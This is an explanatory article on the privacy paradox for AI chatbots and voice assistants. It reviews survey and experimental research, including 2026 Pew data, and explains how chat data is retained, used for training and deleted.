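# Privacy and AI assistants: what people say and what they do

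## What the privacy paradox is and what AI assistants record

The privacy paradox is researchers' name for a common pattern in which people say they worry about privacy but do little to protect it. For example, a woman might tell a pollster that companies collect too much data about people like her, then paste a letter from her hospital into ChatGPT that evening to ask what the diagnosis means. The phrase is two decades older than today's chatbots, and its critics doubt that the pattern is a paradox. It now matters for AI assistants, which include voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa and chatbots such as ChatGPT. They answer requests in ordinary language, usually by sending them to a company's servers, and a good answer often depends on personal details.

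Stated concern is what people say about privacy when asked, usually in a survey. Disclosure means giving personal information to an assistant, knowingly or not. Protective behaviour is anything a user does to limit the collection or use of data, such as deleting chats, changing a setting or leaving out details. A person can disclose and protect at the same time. For example, the woman with the hospital letter may paste in the diagnosis but cut her name and date of birth.

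### From online shops to social networks

The first studies were about shopping. *Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour* (Kokolakis, 2015), a review of 51 articles, traces the phrase "privacy paradox" to Brown's 2001 interviews with online shoppers. The shoppers feared that companies gathered too much information about them, but they kept buying and used loyalty cards for the discounts. Also in 2001, Spiekermann and colleagues ran an experiment in which participants filled in a questionnaire about their privacy preferences and then visited an online store, where an animated sales bot questioned them as they shopped. They answered most of its questions, even highly personal ones. In a 2005 survey by Acquisti and Grossklags, about 89% of respondents described themselves as moderately or very concerned about privacy, but more than 21% of the same sample admitted that they had given out their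 social security number for discounts, better services or recommendations.

Barnes applied the phrase "privacy paradox" to social networks in 2006. She described adults worrying about privacy while teenagers gave away personal information, often because they did not realise how public the internet was. The University of Sydney's *Young people are the most likely to take action* (2014) casts doubt on this picture of careless teenagers. It found that younger people were more likely than older ones to have acted to protect their privacy on social networks, even after the researchers allowed for education and other differences.

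A 2007 paper by Norberg, Horne and Horne popularized the term "privacy paradox". The researchers asked students how willing they would be to disclose specific information. Several weeks later, a market researcher asked the same students for the same kinds of information, and they disclosed significantly more than they had said they would. In a second study with the same design, perceived risk influenced what students said they would disclose, but the researchers found no support for their hypothesis that trust influenced what students actually disclosed.

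### Three comparisons under one name

These studies measure different things. Some compare people's general privacy concern with their use of a service, some compare what people intend to disclose with what they do disclose, and some compare concern about a specific practice with what people do about that practice.

*Imagined Communities* (Acquisti and Gross, 2006) surveyed 294 people at a US university, when Facebook still admitted only college and high-school communities, and compared their answers with data from the site. Nearly 90% of the undergraduates most concerned about threats to their privacy had joined anyway. Joining didn't require posting a home address or phone number, so a student who worried about privacy could join to find her classmates and share little on her profile without contradicting herself. For the same reason, worried people's use of ChatGPT is weak evidence that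 they act against their concerns.

The study by Norberg and colleagues compares what students said they would disclose with what they actually disclosed. The students disclosed more than they had predicted, which is good reason to distrust surveys that ask people what they would disclose. But a wrong prediction does not by itself show a conflict of values. The students may not have pictured any particular purpose when they filled in the form, and then found it hard to refuse a request from an actual person.

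Acquisti and Gross came closer to a real test by comparing a specific fear with a specific act. They asked how worried people would be if a stranger knew where they lived and the location and schedule of their classes. Of those who chose the top of the seven-point scale, almost 16% had put both pieces of information on Facebook. Almost 22% gave at least their address, compared with roughly a quarter of all members surveyed, so the most worried were hardly more careful than members overall. Even here, what looks like a contradiction can be a gap in knowledge, because a student who believed that only her friends could see her timetable was not acting against her fear of strangers. By default, anyone at the same university could read a member's profile, and 18% of members either did not know whether Facebook let them control this or thought that it did not.

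According to the principle of compatibility in psychology, an attitude predicts an act well only when both measures refer to the same action, target, context and time. Worry about "privacy" might be worry about hackers, employers, advertisers or the police, and no single setting in an app deals with all of them. If the worry and the act concern the same practice and still don't match, most of the innocent explanations no longer apply, and either the person is inconsistent or something specific stopped her from acting.

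Peng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trade-Off*, checked whether 119 studies had measured the costs of disclosure and disclosure itself on the same dimension of privacy. A study was mismatched if, for example, it measured one as data collection and the other as intimate talk. Of the studies that found no significant link between costs and disclosure, 66% were mismatched, compared with 32% of those that found a link. Mismatched studies were therefore more likely to find no significant link, but about a third of the studies that found none had matching measures.

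Whether people's behaviour seems to contradict their attitudes can depend on which attitude it is compared with. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 people in the UK who used chatbots at least monthly. Only 7% had opted out of letting the company train on their chats, that is, use them to improve later versions of its AI model. This looks like a paradox when compared with the general worry about privacy that polls record. But 74% of the same people were not at all concerned, or only slightly concerned, about training, so for them not opting out was consistent with their views.

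### How closely concern and behaviour go together

The meta-analysis *Online privacy concerns and privacy management* (Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcılar, 2017) combined the results of 166 studies from 34 countries, with 75,269 participants. Privacy concern did not predict whether people used social networks, but more concerned people shared less information. *Does the privacy paradox exist?* (Dienlin and Sun, 2021) reports a correlation of r = −0.13 between concern and information sharing, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to −0.07.

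A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other. For −0.13, that share is under 2%. Suppose we split a group of people into a more worried half and a less worried half, and separately into a half that shares more and a half that shares less. If worry made no difference, 50 of every 100 people in the more worried half would be in the half that shares less. With a correlation of −0.13 and scores that follow a bell curve, about 54 would be. Worried people are slightly more careful on average, but knowing that a particular person is worried barely helps predict what she will type.

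Yu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A meta-analysis to explore privacy cognition and information disclosure of internet users*, pooled 104 studies with 42,256 participants. They concluded that the paradox was real because privacy concern affected what people intended to disclose but not what they actually disclosed. Dienlin and Sun reanalysed the data and disagreed. The plain correlation between concern and disclosure was −0.063, which is tiny but statistically significant. Yu and colleagues had tested only the effect that remained after accounting for intention and perceived risk. That leaves out most of the relevant effect, since concern presumably influences disclosure through intentions. They had also misreported a measure of how well their model fitted the data by a factor of ten. People who saw sharing as risky did share less (r = −0.165).

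To judge whether such small numbers matter, Dienlin and Sun set a threshold of 0.05 and treated anything weaker as no effect. The whole interval from Baruh and colleagues lies beyond that threshold, which counts against the paradox. The interval from Yu and colleagues, roughly −0.12 to −0.005, crosses it and is inconclusive. The choice of threshold matters a good deal, because both intervals would cross it at 0.10. Dienlin also declares in the paper that most of his earlier studies went against the paradox, so he is not neutral, though he and Sun published their reanalysis for others to check.

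Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure privacy concern. In *Understanding the effects of conceptual and analytical choices*, Masur (2023) used three rounds of representative surveys from the 27 EU member states, conducted from 2011 to 2019 with about 9,000 to 11,400 people in each round. Masur analysed the data in many different ways to see how much the results changed. According to Peng and colleagues, the choice of how to measure concern accounted for about 55% of the variation in the results. Questions that closely matched the behaviour being studied showed stronger and more consistent links to it than broad questions did.

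Worry about privacy therefore probably makes some difference to behaviour, contrary to the strict version of the paradox. The evidence still fits a looser version, in which the difference is small and less than most people would expect from the strength of feeling in polls. Much of this evidence comes from asking people once about their own behaviour, and Kokolakis urged researchers to look at actual behaviour instead. For assistants, that means records of what users typed and which settings they changed.

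### Five explanations

A worried user's inaction looks the same whatever caused it. There are five possible explanations, and more than one can be true of the same person.

According to the privacy calculus theory, people weigh the benefit of disclosure against its risk, and disclose when the benefit seems greater. The woman with the letter wants to understand her diagnosis tonight, and the chance that the text will hurt her later seems small. If the theory is right, disclosure should rise when the reward grows and fall when the risk grows. Kokolakis describes a 2012 experiment of this sort by Beresford and colleagues. Buyers chose between two nearly identical DVD stores, one of which asked for their income and date of birth, the other for their favourite colour and year of birth. When the more intrusive store was one euro cheaper, almost everyone chose it. When prices were equal, buyers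 split evenly, which is hard to reconcile with the theory because anyone who gave the risk any weight should have preferred the store that asked for less. The theory also becomes impossible to test if every disclosure is taken as proof that the benefit was larger.

In one version of the privacy calculus, people weigh benefits against risks poorly. Acquisti argued in 2004 that they overvalue immediate benefits and discount later harms. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, ran an online field experiment to distinguish this kind of temptation from a rational response to uncertainty, and concluded that uncertainty about the risks drives the seemingly paradoxical choices.

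A simpler explanation is that users may not know what a company collects or that a privacy control exists. Only 29% of the UK chatbot users knew that they could opt out of training. This figure offers some support, but people might behave the same way once informed, so a change in behaviour after they learn the facts would be stronger evidence. Tsai and colleagues found such a change in a 2011 study, which Kokolakis also reviews. They gave shoppers a search engine that displayed a compact summary of each shop's privacy practices. The shoppers took this information into account and bought from shops with medium or high privacy protection.

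Defaults and effort may also explain the gap. A default is the setting that applies if the user does nothing. Under opt-out, the company uses the data unless the user refuses, and under opt-in, it uses the data only if the user agrees. If this explanation is right, reversing the default should change the setting most people end up with without changing their opinions, and each extra menu on the way to a setting should make some people who meant to change it give up. A company that reverses its own default, as Anthropic did for its chatbot Claude in 2025, comes close to testing this.

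Resignation, which some researchers call privacy cynicism, means doing nothing about privacy because one believes that nothing will work. One participant in a survey by Malki and colleagues said that even people who avoid the apps are "still hoovered up as a data point". Resignation is hard to tell from indifference from the outside, but if users were offered a protection they believed in, such as a setting or a rival assistant, only the resigned ones should take it. Distrust does not always lead to resignation. Some participants in the same survey responded to it by guarding their information more closely.

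Explanations based on the privacy calculus, ignorance, defaults and resignation all assume that there is a gap between concern and behaviour. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity challenges that assumption. She defines privacy as information flowing in ways that fit the setting in which someone shared it. Judging a flow requires knowing whose information it is, who sends and receives it, what kind it is and on what terms it moves. A patient can consistently show a chatbot a hospital letter to have it explained and be furious if an advertiser obtains it. The theory predicts that people will react differently to the same information as the recipient or purpose changes, and will act accordingly. The law professor Daniel Solove makes a related objection, that a choice in one situation reveals little about how much someone values privacy in general.

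People's reactions, at least, fit the theory. In the UK survey, 9% were quite or very concerned about the company training on chats, and 25% about its staff reading them. The share was 52% for selling insights about a user's health to advertisers and 59% for selling financial predictions to credit agencies. But the privacy calculus would predict much the same order, because a damaged credit score also harms the user more than training a chatbot does. Telling the two theories apart requires a case where the harm stays constant and only the setting changes.

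### What happens to a message

When the woman presses send, the app passes her letter to the company's servers, where the AI model computes a reply. Most chatbots require an email address to open an account, so the company can usually connect the letter to her account even if she has removed her name from it. A request to a voice assistant usually takes much the same route, but as recorded speech instead of typed text.

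The company then stores the conversation, and the user sees it in her chat history. The time the company keeps it, called retention, can be long. Staff may also read it. When Malki and colleagues described this practice to the UK users, 91% thought it was possible, but only 40% had heard of it before.

If the settings allow, the conversation may also become training material. A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which it uses to predict what comes next in a text. During training, a program runs text through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this over an enormous quantity of text, of which the hospital letter would be a small part.

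Many assistants also have a memory feature, which users easily confuse with training. The system extracts facts from a conversation, for example that the user has diabetes, and saves them. When she starts a new conversation, it retrieves the relevant facts and adds them to the text the model works from. This doesn't change the model's weights, although a company could separately decide to train on the saved facts. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China and found that they held several incompatible beliefs about memory. Some thought it ended with the chat window, which could make a user less careful than she means to be. Others thought their conversations went straight into the model's general knowledge, where strangers might come across them.

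Deleting the chat removes it from the screen at once, but the company may keep its copy for longer. OpenAI's standard period for deleted chats was 30 days when Malki and colleagues wrote. Saved memories are stored separately, so the user may have to delete those too. Once the company has erased its copy, it can no longer use the letter in future training, but this doesn't change a model that has already trained on it.

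An engineer cannot find the letter in the model and delete it, because training on it changed a great many of the model's numerical weights by tiny amounts. Training on everything else changed the same weights, and there is no record of which text contributed what. To be sure of removing the letter's influence, the company would have to retrain the model from scratch without it, and no company can do that for every request. Researchers are developing shortcuts, known as machine unlearning, but Malki and colleagues describe them as unreliable on large language models and found no widespread use of them in industry. The methods usually rely on private information coming in separable items, and the information in a letter about somebody's illness is seldom that easy to separate.

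The letter usually leaves only a slight shift in the model's predictions, so the model can't necessarily reproduce it. But models do memorise some passages, and Carlini and colleagues extracted people's names, addresses and social media profiles from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Few users have reason to know this. Deleting chats was the most common protective step in the UK survey, and 31% had done it. When asked what deletion would do, 43% expected it to clear what the model had learned from their data, immediately or within days.

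## The 2026 Pew surveys: worry about privacy and use of chatbots

Claims that people worry about AI and use it anyway usually begin with two percentages from a poll. For the United States, a good recent source is the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation that surveyed 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of adults use AI chatbots, up from 33% in August 2024, and that 71% expect the growing use of AI to make their personal information less secure.

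### What Pew asked

On privacy, Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) will make your personal information" more secure or less secure, or will not make much difference. Only 3% chose "more secure". Another 10% expected little difference, and 16% were not sure.

Respondents to this question were making a prediction. Someone can expect her data to become less secure without minding much, so "worried" is a shorthand that probably overstates how the 71% feel. The question was also about AI in general. When Pew asked what type of AI came to mind first, 29% named chatbots, and the rest gave answers such as robots, search engines and scams. Many of the 71% may therefore have had something other than chatbots in mind.

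In 2026, Pew asked whether people "ever use" a chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. In 2024, it asked whether they had "ever used" one, and only asked people who had heard of chatbots. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and stopped would have counted as a user in 2024 but not in 2026, so the rise from 33% to 49% probably understates the growth. The 49% includes both daily users (about 24% of adults) and people who use a chatbot less often than several times a week (15%).

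### What two totals can show

The 71% and 49% figures are consistent with anywhere from about 41% to 100% of chatbot users being worried, so they don't establish that most are. In a group of 100 adults who match the country exactly, 71 expect AI to make their information less secure and 29 don't. The group has 49 chatbot users, so even if all 29 unworried adults use chatbots, the other 20 users, or about 41%, must be worried. It is also possible that all 49 users are among the 71 worried adults.

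| Overlap between worry and use | Worried users | Worried non-users |
|---|---|---|
| As small as possible | 20 of 49 (41%) | 51 of 51 (100%) |
| What chance alone would produce | 35 of 49 (71%) | 36 of 51 (71%) |
| As large as possible | 49 of 49 (100%) | 22 of 51 (43%) |

In the top row, worry is closely associated with not using chatbots, so there is little paradox to explain. In the bottom row, people who use chatbots worry far more than people who don't. Pew's totals are consistent with both rows and with everything between them.

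The guaranteed overlap is much smaller for less common activities. Some 35% of adults have a smart speaker such as an Amazon Echo, so at least 6% must both own one and expect AI to make their data less secure. About 20% ask chatbots for medical advice. Added to the 71% who expect AI to make their data less secure, that comes to less than 100%, so the totals don't prove that anyone is in both groups, though some people almost certainly are. Sampling error has a smaller effect on the overlap. Pew puts it at 1.6 percentage points for the full sample, and if the totals for worry and chatbot use were both too high by that much, at least 17% of adults would still be worried users.

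Gottfried and colleagues do not split the answers to the privacy question by whether people use chatbots, which would settle the matter. They also do not split the 71% by age, but they do so for chatbot use and general pessimism about AI. Use falls with age, from 66% of adults under 30 and 61% of those aged 30 to 49 to 42% of those aged 50 to 64 and 23% of those 65 and over. Yet the youngest adults are also the most pessimistic. Among the under-30s, 37% expect AI to affect them personally for the worse over the next 20 years, compared with 28% of people 65 and over, who are more often unsure.

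Age groups that are more pessimistic also use chatbots more. The pattern reverses for income, with upper-income adults more likely than lower-income adults to use chatbots (66% against 41%) and less likely to expect personal harm (24% against 32%). The two comparisons therefore suggest opposite answers to whether pessimism keeps people from using chatbots. Neither can show whether pessimistic individuals use them less, because the groups differ in too many other ways, such as the kind of work people do.

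The closest data to the missing table comes from Britain. In the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI*, 26% of people who used AI weekly saw it as a risk to society, compared with 56% of non-users. That would put Britain towards the top row of the table if worry about privacy follows the same pattern as worry about society, which it may not. The direction of cause is also unclear, since people may lose their fear of AI by using it.

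Another way to avoid this problem is to ask only users about worry. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey on health, 26% of people who used chatbots for health said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable sharing personal health information with one (*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use Chatbots for Health*). This shows that some users are uneasy, but not how many uneasy people have avoided chatbots.

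### Why half of adults stay away

Pew asked the 2,502 people in its February sample who did not use chatbots to rate five possible reasons for not using them. *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Major or minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 83% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 79% |
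| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 76% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 55% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 14% |

In October 2026, Pew published another analysis of these non-users, "Why don't some people use chatbots?". It used the same February answers, according to the FingerLakes1.com news article *Pew finds privacy and accuracy concerns keep many adults off AI chatbots* (2026), so the October figures do not independently confirm the earlier ones.

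Non-users are 51% of adults, and 54% of them gave privacy as a major reason for not using chatbots. That is more than a quarter of all adults, a larger group than daily chatbot users. Their behavior matches the worry they report, but discussions of the privacy paradox rarely mention them.

Many of these non-users might not use a chatbot even if they trusted it with their data, because most of them also lacked interest. People could give several reasons. Among non-users, 83% were uninterested to some degree and 79% were concerned about their information, so at least 62% gave both reasons. Only 16% of non-users, or about 8% of all adults, said that lack of interest played no part, so at most that many were interested in chatbots and held back at least partly by privacy.

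That ceiling is lower than the headline figure suggests, but it assumes that people separate the two reasons cleanly, and they may not. Distrust of AI companies may be why someone describes herself as uninterested. The survey may also overstate concern about privacy, because Pew offered it on a list of reasons. Someone who had never thought about privacy before the survey might tick it as a respectable reason for avoiding something she didn't want to do anyway.

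In F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), a survey covering the United States and Britain, 51.4% of non-users said they would still not use a chatbot that came with a strong security guarantee. F-Secure sells security software and is not a neutral pollster, but it would hardly gain from finding that such a guarantee fails to persuade half of non-users. The finding fits Pew's results, which suggest that privacy is one objection among several for a large group. Roughly two-thirds of Pew's non-users thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and 40% said "not at all likely".

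The reasons non-users gave also help narrow the range in the first table. If every non-user who gave privacy as a major reason would also say that AI makes personal information less secure, then at least 27 or 28 of the 71 worried adults are non-users, and at most 89% of users can be worried. If the same is true of those who gave privacy as a minor reason, the maximum falls to 63%. Neither assumption is certain, because a person might avoid chatbots over privacy but be unsure about the effect of AI in general. Still, these assumptions make the bottom row of the table, where every user is worried, look unlikely.

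### The worried people whom user studies miss

Many studies of chatbots and privacy, including the UK survey by Malki and colleagues, recruit only users. This makes sense if the aim is to learn what users do, but it can create an apparent paradox.

Suppose that 50 people in a group of 100 worry about privacy, and 25 of them avoid chatbots because of it. Of the other 50 people, 10 avoid chatbots for unrelated reasons. Worry has cut use from 80% to 50%, a large effect. But a researcher who surveys only the 65 users will meet 25 worried people who use chatbots anyway and none of the 25 whom worry kept away, so she might well conclude that worry makes no difference.

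People who use a chatbot despite worrying about privacy are likely to have a strong reason for it, such as an illness that nobody has explained to them properly, and so they have more to disclose. In a comparison, worried and unworried users may therefore appear to disclose about equally, even if worry makes each person hold something back.

How much this distortion matters depends on how many people stay away because they worry about privacy. For social networks that number may be small, since a meta-analysis by Baruh and colleagues found that concern did not predict use. Chatbots are newer, and half of American adults still don't use them, so the distortion could be larger.

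Pew's survey is much less exposed to this problem, because Pew recruits by post from a random sample of addresses and includes people who have never used a chatbot. But some risk remains. Of the panel members invited to the February survey, 87% answered, but the response rate was 3% after counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or had since dropped out. Pew weights the answers so that the sample matches the country on age, education, race, internet use and other characteristics, but not on attitude to privacy, for which there is no official benchmark. If people who guard their information closely also tend to throw away letters from pollsters, the true share of people who worry about privacy and don't use chatbots is higher than Pew's estimate.

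### What users object to

The phrases "less secure" and "how their personal information will be used" don't identify which practices people mind. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, tried to find out which ones they do mind through an experiment with 300 US adults who used ChatGPT. Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which someone had shared the participant's ChatGPT conversations with another organisation. For each scenario, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that this was an appropriate use of their data, and how much they agreed that it would concern them.

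A computer generated each vignette by randomly filling seven gaps in a template: the recipient, the recipient's location, the purpose, the type of conversation, whether the user had been asked or told, whether the data were anonymous, and whether identifying details had been removed. One vignette might describe an insurance company in China that received all of a user's health conversations to personalise advertising, without her knowledge and with her name left in. Another might describe a US hospital studying the risks of AI with the user's consent.

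Random filling separates the effects of the different factors. In real life, hospitals and insurers want data for different purposes and under different rules, so it is hard to tell whether people dislike insurers or what insurers do. In the experiment, insurers and hospitals appear about equally often with each purpose, and with and without consent. If insurers still receive lower ratings on average, the recipient itself must be the cause. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the 9,000 pairs of ratings to estimate each factor's contribution, while allowing for some people rating everything higher than others do.

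The researchers expected participants to object more to an insurer or a big technology company than to a hospital, but found no detectable difference. The estimated gap in appropriateness between a big technology company and a hospital was 1.3 points out of 100, in the company's favour, with a standard error of 1.1. That estimate is hard to reconcile with a gap of more than about four points in either direction. Neither the purpose (advertising, fighting terrorism or improving the chatbot) nor the type of conversation made a detectable difference. The published appropriateness figures for China and the European Union match two of the figures for recipients to the last digit, which looks like a copying error, but the separate ratings of concern show no significant effect of location.

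Three safeguards did affect ratings of appropriateness, which fell by 4.2 points when nobody had told the user about the data collection, by 2.0 points when identifying details remained in the text, and by 1.4 points when the data were not anonymous. Tran and colleagues describe the first of these as an effect of informed consent. Their estimates suggest that it comes mostly from informing users, because telling them scored about as well as asking their permission in advance, with a difference of only 0.4 points.

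All of these effects are small compared with the general disapproval. With a US hospital as the recipient, improving the chatbot as the purpose and every safeguard in place, the model's predicted rating was 41, already on the "inappropriate" side of the midpoint. Removing all three safeguards lowers it to about 34. On average, participants accepted none of the recipients and purposes they were asked about. They seem to have objected above all to their conversations leaving ChatGPT.

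This only partly fits Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. The effect of the safeguards supports the theory, but the theory also implies that who receives the information should matter, as it seemed to for the UK users Malki and colleagues surveyed.

The experiment is a weaker test of contextual integrity than it looks, because the theory depends on the fit between recipient and purpose. A patient may welcome a hospital that assesses her mental health and resent one that personalises advertising. The random template produced both scenarios, but the model estimated one average effect for hospitals across all purposes, so approval of the first and anger at the second could cancel out. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cannot isolate such complex flows.

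Participants may also have skimmed the vignettes. In a pilot, the researchers required people to spend at least five seconds on each one, and the survey took notably longer, which implies that many had been spending less than that. They dropped the requirement because participants disliked it. Each vignette began with one long sentence that gave the recipient, location and purpose. The three safeguards that made a difference came at the end in their own short sentences, where a hurried reader would easily spot them.

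In a simpler set of questions in the same study, participants did distinguish between places where their chat history might be used. They were fairly willing to let a chatbot use it to personalise its answers, with an average of 63 on the 100-point scale. They were close to neutral about using it to improve their search results (48), and opposed to using it to make their social media posts more popular (27). The information was the same in each case, but people liked the idea less the further the information moved from where they had typed it. The benefit also differed, though, and some participants may not have cared how popular their posts were. Tran and colleagues added these questions after registering their study plan, so the finding needs to be replicated.

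### Sensitive conversations and the people who have them

Of the same 300 users, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. They considered these conversations more sensitive than email or social media posts, but less sensitive than phone calls and text messages. Yet 47% asked ChatGPT for health or wellness advice, 35% discussed their personal finances with it and 27% used it for mental health support. By the arithmetic used above, at least 29% of participants both considered chatbot conversations sensitive and asked ChatGPT for health or wellness advice.

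Tran and colleagues see a gap between concern and behaviour here, but people can consider a subject sensitive and still be willing to discuss it. Most people would call a talk with their doctor sensitive and would still have it, because they expect the doctor to keep it confidential. A question about wellness can also be impersonal, such as how to stretch a sore calf.

Users don't trust ChatGPT as they trust a doctor, which weakens that defence of them. Participants tended to disagree that their chats would stay private (40 on the 100-point scale, where 50 is neutral) and to agree that they had privacy concerns about them (64). At least some participants seem to have discussed sensitive matters in chats they didn't believe were private. This is closer to a real paradox than anything in Pew's totals, but the published averages don't show whether the people with the most doubts were the ones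 discussing their health. The sample was also younger and better educated than the country as a whole, with an average age of 36.

### Is the pattern American?

British answers are similar to American ones. *Consumer concerns about how businesses handle their data and use AI* reports a regular survey by Which?, the UK consumer organisation, of about 2,000 adults, weighted to represent the adult population. In May, 69% were fairly or very worried about how businesses use AI in ways that affect them as consumers. Which? asked about worry directly, unlike Pew, but the figure is nearly the same. When the questions did not mention AI, 72% were worried about the security of the data they share, and 71% about how businesses collect and use data about them. Much of the worry that polls attribute to AI may therefore be an older worry about companies and data. Trust is also low. Ipsos' *The British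 reserve* reports that 37% of Britons in a 32-country survey from 2026 trust that companies using AI will protect their data.

Non-users in South Korea also often cite a lack of interest. *AI 챗봇 안 쓰는 미국 성인 51%, 거절인가 밀려남인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean essay on whether non-users refuse chatbots or get left behind, cites a South Korean government survey of 50,750 people aged three and over. In the survey, 55.5% did not use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, and 49.5% of those non-users gave lack of interest or need as their reason. About a quarter of non-users in their sixties said they did not know how to use it.

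A yes-or-no question about use doesn't identify people who use AI but limit their use. In June 2026 the pollster Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 UK adults for King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*. More than four in ten were limiting their use, and the most common reason, which 29% chose, was concern about data privacy, security and compliance. Pew would count most such people as users, and a critic might cite them as evidence for the paradox, even though they are acting on their concern. In the same survey, 70% thought they would find it difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to. People who believe this may see little privacy to gain from giving up ChatGPT, even if they worry about privacy.

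## An MIT experiment on giving up private data for small rewards

People can say they value privacy in a poll without giving anything up, but an experiment can require a trade-off. In 2014, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) offered undergraduates $100 each in bitcoin to encourage them to try the digital currency, and 3,108 students took part. The economists Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker used the sign-up to test how students treated private information when they could gain a small reward or save a little effort. They released their working paper, "The Digital Privacy Paradox", in 2017. A revised version with a fourth author, Alex Moehring, appeared in a journal as *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026).

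### Pizza, wallets and encryption

Athey and colleagues asked students for their friends' email addresses. They offered a randomly chosen group free pizza in return and offered the others nothing. Students who wanted to shield their friends could enter addresses that didn't work. Because the groups were random, they should have cared about privacy equally on average, so a clear difference in their answers must come from the pizza. The researchers found that this small incentive sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy.

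Students' stated views on privacy did not predict their behavior well. Athey told Stanford News (2017) that people express frustration at losing their privacy, but that "they tend not to make choices that correspond to those preferences".

The privacy calculus predicts that people will disclose more when the reward grows, so it is no paradox that pizza changes their behaviour. The result is a problem for that theory only if the offer influenced students who said they cared a great deal about privacy as much as it influenced everyone else. Even then, those students might have been more protective than the others before the offer.

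Students also had to choose a digital wallet, the software that would hold their bitcoin. The choice affected who could watch their transactions: the company behind the wallet, the government, or the public, since anyone can read the ledger of bitcoin payments. The researchers listed the wallets in random order, and a wallet's position had a "tangible effect" on which one students adopted, often against the privacy preferences they had stated. The privacy calculus explains this result less well than it explains the pizza result, and less well than effort and inattention do. The order changes neither the benefit of a wallet nor its risk, and reading to the end of a short list takes seconds.

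In the last part of the experiment, a randomly chosen group of students read extra text about encryption that sounded reassuring but was irrelevant to the surveillance they faced. These students became less likely to avoid surveillance, whatever they had said about privacy. Advertising encrypted connections might have the same effect on a chatbot's users, although this encryption doesn't stop the company from reading messages once they reach its server.

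Athey and colleagues also report that giving people more information about the trade-offs did not make them less likely to go against their stated preferences. This finding counts against ignorance as the main explanation. It also seems to conflict with the shopping study by Tsai and colleagues, in which privacy information did change where people bought. The results may differ because the shoppers saw a compact summary next to each option, which is easier to act on than an account of several kinds of surveillance.

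The students were young and comfortable with technology, and most governments would have little interest in the small sum they handled. The effect of list order also shows only that some students had no firm preference among wallets, because those who would have picked the same wallet from any position did not contribute to the effect.

### Two dollars for an anonymous gift card

*What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) put a cash price on people's own data, whereas the MIT experiment offered pizza, which had no exact price, for somebody else's information. Over three weekend days, research assistants stood at the entrances of two women's clothing stores in a mall near Pittsburgh and offered shoppers a gift card for filling in a survey about spending money. The survey was a decoy, and the researchers wanted to see which card each woman took when she came out. She could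 choose an anonymous $10 card or a $12 card whose transactions the researchers would link to her name.

Of the 349 women who took part, 92% came back for a card. The assistants did not know the hypotheses and were trained to avoid words such as "privacy" and "tracked". They gave some women one of the two cards and then asked if they wanted to swap it for the other. Others chose between the two cards after hearing one or the other described first.

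| How the choice began | Took the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Shopper already held the anonymous $10 card | 37 of 71 (52.1%) |
| Open choice, anonymous card described first | 35 of 83 (42.2%) |
| Open choice, named card described first | 16 of 60 (26.7%) |
| Shopper already held the named $12 card | 6 of 62 (9.7%) |

Everyone in the table faced the same two outcomes, $10 with anonymity or $12 without it. Women who started with the anonymous card were five times as likely to end up with it as women who would have had to give up $2 to get it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. In standard economic theory, the starting card should make no difference, because a shopper takes whichever outcome she prefers. The effect of the order in which the cards were described is less certain (p = 0.056).

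A fifth group chose between an anonymous card worth $12 and a named card worth $10, and 95.7% took the anonymous one. This confirms that the women understood the choice, but it is weak evidence about privacy because the anonymous card was also worth more.

Reluctance to make an effort doesn't explain much, because both bins of cards were within arm's reach. In the two open-choice groups combined, 36% took the anonymous card. Starting with that card raised the share to 52%, and starting with the other card lowered it to 10%.

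Economists distinguish willingness to accept, the least a person would take to give something up, from willingness to pay, the most they would pay to get it. The first is usually larger, probably because a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Acquisti and colleagues put the ratio of the first to the second at 5.5 for privacy, against an average of 2.9 for ordinary private goods. To calculate this, they assumed that each woman valued anonymity at either $2 or nothing. If the women who took the $12 card valued anonymity at $1, the average willingness to accept would be $1.52, the average willingness to pay would be $1.10, and the ratio would be only 1.4. The change in what people chose is therefore much better established than the ratio.

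Chatbot users can face either version of this choice, depending on whether the company's default settings protect or expose their conversations. If the defaults expose them and few users opt out, that would be weak evidence of how much the same users would demand to give up privacy they already had.

### Solove's objection

In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, Solove (2021) argues that both sides of the usual debate misunderstand such experiments. Some commentators infer from people's behaviour that they value privacy little. Others reply that biases, confusing design and inertia distort the behaviour. Solove finds the reply more convincing but thinks it wrongly accepts that people's behaviour is inconsistent with what they say about privacy.

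People who tell a pollster that they value privacy are saying how important it is to them in general. When they hand over data, they are judging how likely they are to be harmed by giving a particular piece of information to a particular recipient at that moment. Someone can value privacy highly and still think that a given shop is unlikely to hurt her.

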